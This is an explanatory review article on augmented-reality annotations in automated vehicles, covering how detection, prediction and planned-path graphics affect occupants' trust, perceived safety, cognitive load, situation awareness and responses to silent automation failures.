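# Augmented-reality annotations in automated vehicles: effects on cognitive load, trust and perceived safety

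## The displays, the levels of automation and what researchers measure

Augmented-reality annotations in automated vehicles are graphics that appear over or beside real objects and stretches of road in an occupant's view. They can mark objects the vehicle has detected, the predicted movements of other road users, and the vehicle's planned path. Some occupants may still have to drive, while others are passengers for the whole trip. Annotations may help either group understand a busy street, but they may also cover part of it, add clutter, or keep attention on a marked pedestrian while an unmarked one steps off the kerb.

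### One street, with and without annotations

For *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) filmed a drive through the busy inner city of Ulm, Germany. People of different ages walk along the side of the street, some cross in front of the car, and at the end a parked vehicle pulls out into traffic. The version without annotations shows what any passenger would see through the windshield, so viewers cannot tell which people and vehicles the automation has detected.

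A second version adds detection annotations, colouring pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signposts yellow. The colours come from semantic segmentation, a computer-vision method that assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Colley and colleagues ran a real neural network on their footage, so viewers can see its failures, such as a person left uncoloured because the network did not recognise them.

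Prediction annotations show what other road users are likely to do in the next few seconds. A circle above each pedestrian and cyclist is light blue if a second network predicts that the person will stay on the pavement, dark blue if it predicts that they will cross, and yellow if their intention is unclear. Rows of arrows ahead of other vehicles show their expected paths, shifting from blue towards pink as certainty falls. The planned-path annotation uses the same arrows for the viewer's own car, starting directly in front of it. When all the annotations are on, blue can indicate a vehicle, a pedestrian's intention and a high-certainty path prediction in the same frame.

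Colley and colleagues drew the arrows in a video editor, taking account of each vehicle's previous path and speed, because they knew of no purely camera-based method for forecasting the paths of vehicles. The arrows that viewers judged were therefore a mock-up, while the pedestrian circles were the output of a working system and included its errors.

Detection, prediction and planned path follow the order in which an automated vehicle processes a scene. The vehicle detects the objects around it, estimates their most likely future states, then plans a manoeuvre that takes both into account. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, no prediction circle appears for that pedestrian, and a viewer who sees only the planned path cannot tell whether the plan allows for them.

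*AR4CAD*, a taxonomy of such graphics (Müller, Colley and colleagues, 2022), sorts them by content slightly differently. "Dynamic environment" elements show the moving road users that the vehicle has detected, and "action" elements show the vehicle's current or planned actions. "Location-specific" elements show things that stay in place, such as traffic signs, the state of the road surface, or the area where roadside sensors extend the vehicle's own view. The yellow signposts in Ulm are in this last category. Müller and colleagues found few location-specific graphics in earlier research, which had concentrated on moving objects and planned actions.

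### From the head-up display to the whole windshield

A head-up display (HUD) projects information into the forward view, usually at a fixed position, so the driver doesn't have to look down at the dashboard. Colley and colleagues review earlier research on manual driving in which drivers controlled steering and speed better with HUDs than with displays lower down. However, the picture is small. Volkswagen's HUD has a virtual screen of 217 by 88 millimetres.

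In an AR-HUD, the graphics line up with real objects or with the road. Müller and colleagues distinguish several degrees of this alignment, from unregistered to contact-analog. Unregistered graphics, such as a speed readout, have no spatial tie to the scene. Contact-analog graphics, such as an arrow that seems to lie on the left-hand lane, look attached to it. An AR-HUD can annotate only what falls inside its display area, so a cyclist at the edge of the driver's view may get no marking even though the car has detected them. A windshield display removes that limit by covering the entire windshield.

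Full coverage makes alignment harder because of parallax. Suppose a display forms its image 3 metres in front of the viewer and frames a pedestrian 30 metres away. The frame fits as long as the viewer's head stays still. If the viewer leans 5 centimetres to the right, the frame lines up with a point 45 centimetres to the left of the pedestrian, roughly the width of a person. In a crowd, it may surround somebody else. A display can reduce the error by tracking the head or by forming its image farther away, but two people in the front seats view the image from different positions.

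Colley and colleagues described displays across the whole windshield as a future prospect and listed parallax among the technical problems. Most experiments therefore simulate these displays. In the Ulm study, people watched the film on their own monitors with the graphics already in the picture. In the study by Müller and colleagues, 18 people sat in a stationary driving simulator and wore a HoloLens, a see-through headset that laid the graphics over film of real test drives. Other teams have built both the street and the vehicle in virtual reality.

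Simulation lets the experimenter show every participant the same pedestrian at the same moment, and Colley and colleagues' software prevented participants from skipping or replaying the film. Simulation also removes many faults of a physical display. On a monitor, the graphic and the road appear on one flat surface, so head movement cannot misalign them and the eye does not have to refocus between them. Sunlight does not wash out the colours. Findings from such studies therefore apply to an idealised windshield display, and a real one could perform worse for reasons unrelated to what it annotates.

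### What the human must still do at each level

The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, according to how the human and the system divide the work. That division also determines how an annotation can be useful.

At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed at the same time. According to a chart by SAE (2021), the driver must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed for safety. Annotations at this level are meant to help the driver find hazards, but a detection annotation marks only what the automation has found. Supervision is most needed for the hazards the automation has missed, and to catch one, the driver has to notice an object without a coloured marking among many that have one.

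At Level 3 the system drives and the person at the wheel may look away, but must take over when the system requests it. Someone who has been reading for ten minutes may then have to find the obstacle, see which lanes are free and choose a manoeuvre, perhaps within seconds. Annotations can prepare them by marking the broken-down lorry ahead or the gap in the next lane. If the person does not respond, the vehicle may fall back on a strategy such as stopping in its lane, according to ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of the SAE standard.

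At Level 4, a person does not need to take over within set conditions, such as inside a mapped district of a city. *Levels of Automation*, a guide by the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the human's role at both Level 4 and Level 5 as "you ride". Some Level 4 vehicles may still prompt a person to drive. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard on NewlyPossible.org, says that the person must respond to a Level 3 prompt to keep the trip safe, but to a Level 4 prompt only to reach the destination. At Level 5, the system can drive anywhere, without set conditions.

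At Level 4 or 5, annotations inform and perhaps reassure passengers but are not necessary for safety. They can show, for instance, that the car has detected a child at the crossing and plans to stop. Müller and colleagues argue that graphics should change from instructive to declarative as automation rises, since the occupant has less and less to react to. For example, an arrow on the road that tells a human driver where to steer would show a passenger the vehicle's planned path.

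Under the ISO/SAE standard, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 in town and Level 3 on the motorway during a single trip, and the same graphics may have to serve the driver's role at both levels. The level also depends on the role the engineers designed the system for, whatever the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 because the coloured view makes the system seem competent is still the driver. Annotations cannot raise a car's level, because the standard excludes systems that inform or warn about hazards from the classification, on the grounds that they neither take over any of the driving nor change the driver's role.

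### Trust, perceived safety, cognitive load and situation awareness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about the automation influence trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it.

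Their definition also shows a weakness in much of the evidence on annotations, because someone watching a film at a desk is not vulnerable to anything the car does. Colley and colleagues asked participants to imagine sitting in the vehicle, so the answers measure how much participants think they would trust it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the automation's capabilities. They describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

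Lee and See also define *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in the car's abilities, say in heavy rain, barely changes the person's trust. Their term *functional specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to separate functions. A passenger might trust the car to see pedestrians but doubt its forecasts of where they will walk. Separate graphics for detection, prediction and planned path could give that passenger grounds for the distinction, whereas a smooth ride without graphics gives few. Colley and colleagues start from Lee and See's advice that designers make automation understandable by "revealing intermediate results", and colouring the pedestrians is a direct way to do that.

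Hoff and Bashir, whose model both Ulm papers summarise, divide trust by its sources. *Dispositional trust* comes from a person's age, culture and personality. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, including how complex the automation is and the person's mental state. *Learned trust* rests on knowledge of the system, acquired both before the first ride and during use. Trust learned during use can change within one drive. In the simulator experiments reported in *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), trust grew during error-free driving, dipped after takeovers and malfunctions, and then recovered. A single short session therefore measures mostly the trust people arrived with and their first impression of the system. Partly for this reason, a later study by Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch annotated drives twice a day for three days.

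Perceived safety is how safe, calm and relaxed a person feels. It differs from measured risk, because a passenger can feel at ease in a car that has failed to detect a cyclist. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task requires. Situation awareness means perceiving what is in a scene, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next.

Trust, perceived safety and cognitive load can change independently. Trust is a passenger's judgement of the vehicle, perceived safety is how safe the passenger feels, and cognitive load is the mental effort of following the scene. A passenger may trust the car and still tense up when a lorry passes very close, or feel calm on an empty street in a car they would never trust in traffic. Extra symbols can raise cognitive load without changing the passenger's opinion of the car. In the Ulm results, predictions raised mental workload, the planned path lowered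 trust, and perceived safety changed only with particular combinations of graphics.

Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people who operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. The operators' situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload increased, with large differences between individuals. An annotation might reduce workload by saving the effort of searching for pedestrians, or increase it by adding the effort of interpreting the colours.

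### The questionnaires and one invented participant

The standard instrument for measuring cognitive load is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It has six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. In NASA's full procedure, researchers combine the six ratings into a weighted average. Many studies of annotations use only the mental demand item, "How much mental and perceptual activity was required?" Participants in Ulm answered it on a scale from 1 (very low) to 20 (very high).

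The short form loses information, but it helps researchers separate load from perceived safety. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, gives the full wording in its entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025). On the frustration item, people rate how insecure and stressed they felt, as against secure and relaxed. This is close to a question about perceived safety, so an overall TLX score mixes load with perceived safety.

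For trust, the Ulm team used part of a questionnaire by the psychologist Moritz Körber. The full questionnaire has 19 items, covering topics from the system's reliability to its developers' intentions. The trust subscale has two, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four more items measure understandability. Two of these are worded negatively, such as "The system reacts unpredictably", so researchers reverse their scores before averaging. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) credited Körber's original paper with 8 of 13 good practices in scale development, and Hart's paper on the TLX with 5. Körber reported a measure of reliability, which Hart did not. The reviewers' count covers only the original papers, so it doesn't reflect decades of later use.

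Researchers in Ulm measured perceived safety on four scales from -3 to +3: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, unsafe to safe, and timid to confident.

Researchers can measure situation awareness by self-rating or by a test. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate the demands of the situation, the attention they could supply, and their understanding of what was going on. In the common ten-item form, the score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), EBSCO's *Situational awareness* explains, the experimenter pauses a simulation and tests people on it. The experimenter might ask where the nearest cyclist was, then check the answer against the recording. SART is quick, but people cannot report what they failed to notice. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen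 earlier reviews, found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, but also concerns about its practicality.

Hanna, an invented participant, watches the Ulm street with all three kinds of annotation. She fills in the questionnaires and then, in an extra round that the real study did not include, answers six questions about a paused scene.

| Measure | Range | Hanna's answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
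| NASA-TLX mental demand | 1 to 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Körber, trust | 1 to 5 | trust 4, rely 3 | 3.5 |
| Körber, understandability | 1 to 5 | 4 and 3; reversed items 2 and 4, which become 4 and 2 | 3.25 |
| Perceived safety | -3 to +3 | relaxed +2, calm +1, safe +2, timid–confident 0 | +1.25 |
| SART | -14 to 46 | understanding 14, demand 15, supply 20 | 14 - (15 - 20) = 19 |
| SAGAT questions | 0 to 100% | 3 of 6 correct | 50% |

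Hanna found the film fairly demanding, trusts the car somewhat and feels mildly safe. Her score of 13 for mental demand combines the effort of following the traffic with the effort of reading the graphics. To separate the two, researchers compare her group's average score with that of other people who saw the same street without annotations. The meaning of the score also depends on the level of automation. A passenger would presumably welcome a lower score, but a very low one from a Level 2 driver might mean they have stopped supervising the car.

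Her self-rated situation awareness (SART) was slightly above the middle of the scale, but she got half the questions on the situation awareness test wrong, including one about the parked vehicle that was about to pull out. Her trust score of 3.5 out of 5 could reflect overtrust, undertrust or about the right level of trust, depending on how many of the pedestrians in the street the car had actually detected, which the questionnaire does not measure.

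## How an overlay competes with the road for attention

Hanna missed the parked vehicle even though it was in plain view. Annotations can contribute to such a miss by covering the vehicle or adding to the clutter she has to search through. A bright or moving graphic elsewhere may also hold her gaze, and markings on other road users may draw her attention away from an unmarked vehicle. But annotations can also help her find things sooner, so their net effect depends on the street and on what the display marks.

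### Less looking down and faster detection

When a driver glances at a head-up display, the road stays in view, at least at the edge of vision. In *How Long Can a Driver (Safely) Glance at an Augmented-Reality Head-Up Display?*, De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2020) found that drivers could take longer glances at an AR-HUD with no loss of driving performance. They concluded that current standards for visual distraction may not apply to AR-HUDs.

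On a dull road, a display may help by giving the driver something to do. In *Can Augmented-Reality Head-Up Display Improve Driving Performance on Monotonous Drives?* (Nachiappan, de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2021), 24 people drove a monotonous route in a simulator. They drove better while doing simple tasks on the AR-HUD, although they found the tasks mentally demanding. Results from quiet roads may not carry over to busy ones. In *Isolating the Effect of Off-Road Glance Duration on Driving Performance* (Smith, Bagalkotkar and colleagues, 2021), 20 experienced drivers kept their eyes on either a head-up or a dashboard display. The choice of display made no detectable difference on a straight, empty road, but among traffic and turns people drove differently with the two displays, even though their glances were similar.

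Marking an object can also shorten the search for it. A red figure stands out among grey ones, so the driver does not have to check each figure in turn. The University of Glasgow's *New research probes effectiveness of AR to improve self-driving car safety* describes a hazard prediction experiment in which visual cues seemed to help distracted drivers follow a developing situation. Distracted drivers are the most likely to look at a hazard without taking it in, so they may benefit most from such cues.

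### A graphic covers what lies behind it

A graphic hides a wider part of the scene at greater distances. An opaque symbol 2 degrees wide, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length, covers 35 centimetres of the scene at 10 metres and 1.75 metres at 50 metres, where it can hide a pedestrian completely.

Designers can reduce the problem with outlines or transparent colours, but even an outline may interfere. In *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces Across Driver Roles*, a survey of 117 studies, Vezzani, Strada and Bottino (2026) warn that a bounding box, the rectangular frame many displays draw around a detected object, can make the pedestrian inside harder to see. They cite an experiment in which drivers interpreted pedestrians' movements correctly almost three times as often with a virtual shadow as with a bounding box. A shadow presumably leaves more of the body visible, including movements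 that show what a pedestrian is about to do, such as the turn of the head and the first step off the kerb.

Current AR-HUDs can hide only part of the view because, according to Vezzani and colleagues, their field of view rarely exceeds 20 degrees. But that part usually includes the road straight ahead, where distant hazards look smallest. A windshield display could cover an object anywhere in the forward view.

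The position of a graphic can affect which hazards people notice, even when it doesn't cover them. Chen, Song and Wang (2023), in *Inattentional blindness to unexpected hazard in augmented reality head-up display assisted driving*, studied hazards that the display had failed to mark. In peripheral vision, people missed more of these hazards when a graphic overlapped them, which is consistent with the graphic hiding them. In central vision, people missed more of the hazards outside the graphic. Nothing covered those hazards, so a more likely explanation is that people had concentrated on the graphic and its contents.

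### Clutter slows the search

Every added symbol is one more thing to look at and reject while searching for something else. In five experiments for *Through the Google Glass*, Lewis and Neider (2016) had people search a display for a target while a single word appeared on Google Glass, a small head-worn screen. The word always disrupted the search, no matter when it appeared and even when the researchers had told people to ignore it.

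Sun, Wu and Spence (2015), in *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention*, examined what happens when two visual tasks share one location, as the road and an AR-HUD do. They showed 45 students between one and eight black spots, scattered across a wide screen for about a tenth of a second, and asked how many there were. After several rounds, an outlined square appeared among the spots without warning. Seven of the 15 students counting two spots noticed the square, compared with one of the 15 counting eight. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. The square was easy to see, since the students reported it 99.8 per cent of the time when they no longer had to count.

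The students also completed 486 rounds knowing that a square might appear, which it did in about one round in 13. They now noticed it 93 per cent of the time. However, they counted correctly in 72.3 per cent of the rounds with a square, compared with 76.4 per cent of those without one, and their average answering time rose from 865 to 1,293 milliseconds.

In a second experiment, 45 other students had to say whether the extra shape was a triangle, a square or a diamond. When a shape appeared, counting accuracy fell from 60 to 50 per cent and counting took about half a second longer. The students identified 92 per cent of the shapes when there were three spots and 81 per cent when there were nine.

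These losses fit biased-competition models of attention better than load theory. In biased-competition models, everything in view competes for processing at the same time, and expectations and visual features influence the outcome, so both tasks should suffer, as they did. In load theory, the main task takes the capacity it needs and other things get what is left, so the extra shape should barely have affected the counting.

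Sun and colleagues compare the spots to traffic and the shape to a warning on an AR-HUD. On this analogy, a warning slows the driver's reading of the traffic, and heavy traffic makes the driver more likely to miss or misread the warning. The two effects would often occur together, because vehicles issue many of their warnings in difficult traffic. The shapes were unrelated to the spots, so the analogy better fits graphics unrelated to what the driver is watching, such as a message about the next motorway exit when there is a cyclist on the left. A box around the cyclist marks something the driver is already looking for, and the experiment does not show how much interference would remain.

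### Six amounts of information in three road scenes

In *Effects of Driving Task Demands and Information Load on AR-HUD Cognitive Efficiency*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of information on the display and compared people with different working memory capacities. They measured working memory, the ability to hold and process information during a task, by having 40 volunteers aged 20 to 27 check sums while memorising letters. They invited the 16 highest and 16 lowest scorers to the main experiment, then excluded five people whose eye-tracking data were too incomplete, leaving 27.

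These participants watched 15-second virtual-reality clips on an ordinary desktop monitor. The clips showed a left turn at an urban intersection, a lane change towards an expressway exit, and a construction zone where a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. When the display cued a manoeuvre, participants responded with a steering wheel or pedals, but they did not control the car in the clip.

At load level 1, the display contained one augmented-reality graphic with the cue. Higher levels added information about the vehicle's state, navigation and road conditions, some of it as icons or text. Li and colleagues calculated a total load for each display using weights derived from ten experts' judgements. The total rose from 0.42 at level 1 to between 1.31 and 1.44 at level 6. Each person saw all 18 combinations of scene and level twice.

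The time people spent looking at the graphics rose steeply in two of the three scenes. Each cell shows the average time in seconds, first for people with high working memory capacity and then for people with low capacity.

| Load level | Urban intersection | Expressway | Construction zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 / 3.5 | 7.0 / 6.8 | 0.6 / 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 / 3.9 | 7.3 / 6.7 | 7.0 / 3.7 |
| 3 | 11.7 / 10.9 | 7.0 / 6.4 | 7.6 / 4.7 |
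| 4 | 11.9 / 10.7 | 7.2 / 6.0 | 11.4 / 10.6 |
| 5 | 11.9 / 11.3 | 6.5 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.0 |
| 6 | 12.1 / 11.9 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 11.6 / 11.1 |

With the fullest displays, people looked at the graphics for more than 11 of the 15 seconds in the intersection and the construction zone. Yet the load level had no significant overall effect on reaction time (p = .129) or on pupil size (p = .996), a common sign of mental effort. The road scene affected reaction time far more. People responded 0.16 to 0.37 seconds more slowly in the construction zone than in the other two scenes, whereas the two memory groups differed by only about 0.03 seconds.

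Li and colleagues conclude that people with low working memory capacity are overloaded from level 4 upwards and need displays at levels 2 to 3, while people with high capacity can handle levels 4 to 6 in easier scenes. The measurements give these thresholds little support. The combination of scene and load affected the two groups differently only in how long they looked at the graphics, not in their reaction times (p = .626). People with low capacity had larger pupils at every load level, so the difference does not show where overload begins. The experiment did not include a questionnaire on mental workload.

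The kind of graphic may have mattered more than the amount of information. Looking time jumped when the display gained a second augmented-reality graphic, which happened at level 3 at the intersection and level 4 in the construction zone. On the expressway, where the display gained only icons and text, looking time stayed flat. Li and colleagues attribute this to the easier driving task, but their design cannot separate the two explanations. Neither explanation fits the earlier rise in the construction zone especially well, because level 2 added only an icon there.

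Reaction time in this experiment also does not measure the main danger of clutter, which is that a full display may make people miss something it does not announce. The clock started when the AR-HUD cue appeared, so the results show only how quickly people respond to what the display announces. Li and colleagues expect their limits to be too generous for real driving, where steering also takes attention, and advise designers to go one or two levels lower.

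### A salient graphic holds the gaze

A graphic attracts the driver's eyes when it appears suddenly, is bright, or moves. The driver then has to read it, decide whether it matters, and return their attention to the road. A moving graphic can keep attracting attention after the driver has understood it.

*Determining the Impact of Augmented Reality Graphic Spatial Location and Motion on Driver Behaviors* (Smith, Gabbard and colleagues, 2021) tested four navigation graphics on 22 drivers in a simulated environment. Fixed graphics generally took less visual attention than animated ones and left drivers more time to scan for hazards. At least for directions in a visually complex city, participants preferred the graphic that stayed in one place on the screen to all of those that appeared to be part of the street.

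A graphic that holds the driver's gaze is most dangerous when something unexpected happens. *Hit the Brakes!* by Smith, Jordan and colleagues (2020) deals with how AR-HUDs affect drivers' responses to such events. At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second, so it covers about 7 metres if the driver looks at a graphic for an extra half second. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 26 metres ahead. A driver who begins to brake after one second, and slows by 8 metres per second every second, stops just short of the pedestrian. If the driver spends another half second looking at a graphic before braking, the car is still going at about 38 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. This calculation assumes that the driver notices nothing from the corner of their eye and that the automation does not brake.

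Drivers can also notice things too late even when they are looking in the right direction. In *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS*, de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025) studied this on the road rather than in a simulator. The more visually demanding the task on the AR-HUD, the worse drivers became at detecting things around them in time. Inattentional blindness was more common in the central field of view, where a HUD is supposed to keep the driver's attention. In her dissertation, *Towards a Safety-Centric Evaluation Framework for Augmented Reality Head-up Displays*, de Oliveira Faria (2025) concludes that glance length is not enough to judge whether a display is safe, because drivers sometimes failed to detect hazards they were looking at.

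This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that drivers can look at an AR-HUD for longer without driving worse. Drivers can keep to a lane partly with peripheral vision, but noticing an unexpected pedestrian takes attention. A study that measures only steering and speed could therefore find no harm from a display that makes drivers miss pedestrians. The looking times in Li and colleagues' table have a similar limitation. If a graphic lies over the road, an eye tracker records the same gaze whether the person is reading the graphic or watching the traffic behind it.

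### Marked objects gain, and unmarked ones may lose

If everything in view competes for attention, a box around one pedestrian should make drivers less aware of the others. In *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested drivers' awareness of each object separately to find out which ones benefit. The title refers to highly autonomous vehicles, but the 20 drivers supervised a Level 2 system in a simulator and had to be ready to brake.

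The car stopped at city junctions and waited for other traffic. At some junctions, red boxes marked certain pedestrians and blue boxes marked certain cars. The simulation then froze and all the road users vanished, as in the SAGAT method. Drivers had to name the areas of the junction that had contained a pedestrian or a car. Each drive included matching pairs of junctions. At one junction in each pair, the simulation froze before the moment when boxes could appear, and at the other it froze one second after. This let Gao and colleagues see how a second with or without boxes changed what the same driver knew.

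Drivers were right about 60 per cent of the targets marked with a box and 52 per cent of the unmarked ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .14). The effect varied greatly between objects. In light traffic, with about five road users at a junction, a box greatly improved awareness of a pedestrian crossing at the far side, straight ahead (p < .0001), and drivers looked at this pedestrian for longer. A box also improved awareness of a car at the far right (p = .02). In dense traffic, with about ten road users, boxes reduced awareness of the two cars in the centre of the view (p = .02).

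Gao and colleagues suggest that the central cars were already easy to see, so the boxes only added to the driver's work in a busy scene. That is plausible, but the evidence for the loss is weak. The study tested eight kinds of target at two traffic densities, and a few results at p = .02 are not very surprising among 16 comparisons. The evidence for the gain with the far pedestrian is much stronger. How long drivers looked at an object was only weakly related to whether they knew it was there, with a correlation of .12.

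The experiment does not show whether people notice unmarked objects less when neighbouring objects are marked. Its "unmarked" figure comes from junctions where the same kinds of target had no boxes. Gao and colleagues did not analyse awareness of the other road users beside the marked ones. The best evidence for such an effect is Chen and colleagues' finding that people missed hazards outside a graphic in central vision. A direct test would be to mark half the pedestrians at a junction, ask participants about the other half, and compare their answers with those from a junction with no markings.

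Based on their results, Gao and colleagues recommend marking only some objects, preferably those that drivers tend to overlook. This would reduce clutter, but it would make supervision harder because drivers could not tell whether the vehicle had missed an unmarked car or the designers had considered it too obvious to mark. If the display marked everything the vehicle detected, drivers could take a missing box as a sign that the vehicle may not have detected the object.

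### When nobody on board has to act

At Levels 4 and 5, the extra 7 metres no longer apply, because the vehicle brakes whether or not a passenger has noticed the pedestrian. A passenger can stare at an animated arrow for ten seconds without making the trip more dangerous. But a passenger who opens the door onto a cycle lane still needs to see an approaching cyclist, and one who accepts a Level 4 vehicle's prompt to drive needs to see everything a driver would.

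Clutter still takes effort to process. Predictions raised the mental workload of the viewers in Ulm, even though they had nothing to do but watch. Unlike a supervising driver, a passenger can look away or turn the graphics off, but then loses any reassurance the graphics offered.

Occlusion and the pull towards marked objects affect what passengers can learn about the car. A passenger who sees a cyclist swerve and feels the car slow down has evidence that the car detected the cyclist. A graphic that covers the cyclist removes that evidence. If the car fails to detect a cyclist and leaves them unmarked, a passenger absorbed in the coloured figures may miss them too, and will then have no reason to trust the car less. Because passengers can miss the same things the car does, an overlay can lead to overtrust even when it has no effect on how the car drives.

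An overlay also has smaller benefits for passengers. It makes a driver safer by reducing the need to look down, but a passenger can look at a tablet or dashboard screen for the whole journey. The case for showing passengers graphics over the road therefore depends on how much easier it is to understand a marking on a pedestrian than a picture of the same pedestrian on a separate screen, which would leave the windshield clear.

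## Driver response when the automation misses a hazard

A *silent failure* occurs when the automation misses or mishandles a hazard and gives no warning. According to *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), this can happen when the system malfunctions, reaches a limit that it cannot recognise, or fails to classify an object, as in a 2016 crash in which a Tesla failed to identify a truck. The system cannot issue a takeover request in these cases because it has not detected the problem.

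According to the *PADA-AD Test*, a standard method for assessing takeovers, a Level 2 car may keep driving towards an object it has not detected, or its system may switch off without warning, and the driver has to notice and intervene. An overlay might help by letting the driver compare what the car has detected, or plans to do, with the street outside. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Awareness to Intent* with 48 drivers, who each went through six silent failures.

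### Four displays and six failures

The drivers were 23 to 42 years old and already familiar with driver assistance. They sat in a moving simulator with a real cabin and a wide projected view of a city. Twelve drivers used each of four displays, half of them by day and half by night.

One group had no overlay. A second saw labelled boxes around the objects the car had detected, with blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and traffic lights. (The Ulm film used red for pedestrians and blue for vehicles.) A third saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds as a semi-transparent green line, with a shaded area for the car's safety margin. A fourth saw both the boxes and the path.

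Three of the hazards were visible from the start: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and a construction zone. The other three were hidden at first. Cross-traffic approached behind trees and fences, one pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board, and another emerged from behind a parked vehicle. Either the hazard or a clue to it, such as the advertising board, was in view for 8 to 15 seconds.

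Wang and colleagues drove the route beforehand and played back the recording, so the automation made the same mistakes for every driver. They counted a takeover when a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel. They also recorded lead time, or how early the driver took control. After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, trust and perceived safety.

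### What a missing box or a bad path can reveal

A missing box reveals a failure only if the display marks everything the car detects and the driver notices the unmarked pedestrian. The planned path can show a conflict directly, because a green line through a pedestrian means the car is not planning to steer around them. The line does not show why, since the car may have missed the pedestrian or may predict that they will move on. Seeing both graphics helps the driver, because a path through a pedestrian without a box suggests that the car has not detected them.

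The two graphics also differ in how early they can expose a failure. At 50 km/h, a path covering three to five seconds reaches 42 to 69 metres ahead, so it shows a conflict at most five seconds before the car gets there. A driver can notice a missing box as soon as the pedestrian comes into view. Neither graphic helps while the pedestrian is hidden behind the advertising board, because there is nobody visible to put a box around and a path past the board looks normal.

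### Boxes raised awareness, and the path raised trust

The table shows the differences Wang and colleagues found, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. A dash means they found no significant difference.

| Comparison | Situation awareness | Trust | Perceived safety | Lead time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, against no overlay | +0.61 (0.17 to 1.04) | – | – | – |
| Path, against no overlay | – | +15.5 (2.4 to 28.7) | – | – |
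| Both, against no overlay | – | +20.8 (8.0 to 33.5) | – | – |
| Night, against day | -0.25 (-0.48 to -0.02) | -7.6 (-14.5 to -0.6) | – | -0.59 (-0.89 to -0.29) |
| Visible hazard, against hidden | – | +8.2 (1.4 to 15.1) | +0.51 (0.33 to 0.70) | +1.06 (0.83 to 1.29) |

Awareness scores ran from 2.3 to 7 and trust scores from 0 to 91. Boxes raised awareness by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the gains in trust were similar. Awareness was also 0.45 points higher (0.04 to 0.87) with boxes alone than with boxes and path together. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fuller display overloaded drivers, which would fit the evidence on clutter, but they did not measure workload.

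The summary of results lists 218 events, and drivers took over in 186 of them, or about 85 per cent. Forty-eight drivers with six events each should give 288, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The type of display had no significant main effect on whether drivers took over (p = .2), but the road and the light had large effects. With the other factors in the model held constant, the odds of a takeover were about nine times as high for visible hazards as for hidden ones, and about 15 times as high by day as by night.

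In Wang and colleagues' study, drivers were less aware at night and took over later and less often. The lower awareness contradicts the "night-time vigilance effect" described in their discussion, in which drivers trust the car less after dark and become more aware. Poorer hazard perception is the simpler explanation, and it agrees with the findings of *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026). The 48 drivers in that study, who had no overlay, detected hazards later after dark and were less likely to react to them. When driving manually, most of them reacted before a potential hazard became a real one, but with the automation on they tended to wait until it had.

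### Why trust rose although the car kept failing

Drivers rated only failures, and the recorded car failed in the same way whichever display they had. Its driving therefore did not justify an extra 15 or 20 points of trust.

The path may have made the car seem more predictable. A driver who sees the green line heading for a pedestrian knows what the car is about to do, even if it is the wrong thing, and this may influence their trust rating. Drivers may also have been rating the display along with the automation. If the line exposes a mistake in time to correct it, a driver could reasonably trust the display more and the automation less. A single trust score cannot separate these judgements, so it would help to ask separately about the car's ability to detect pedestrians, its choice of manoeuvre and the accuracy of the display.

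Drivers may also have gained trust during normal driving between the failures, when the path went around hazards and they repeatedly saw the car make a sensible plan and carry it out. Boxes show only that the car has detected something, which is weaker evidence that it will respond properly. In a failure, a missing box also reveals a basic fault, because the car has not detected a person the driver can see. This might cancel some of the trust that boxes build at other times.

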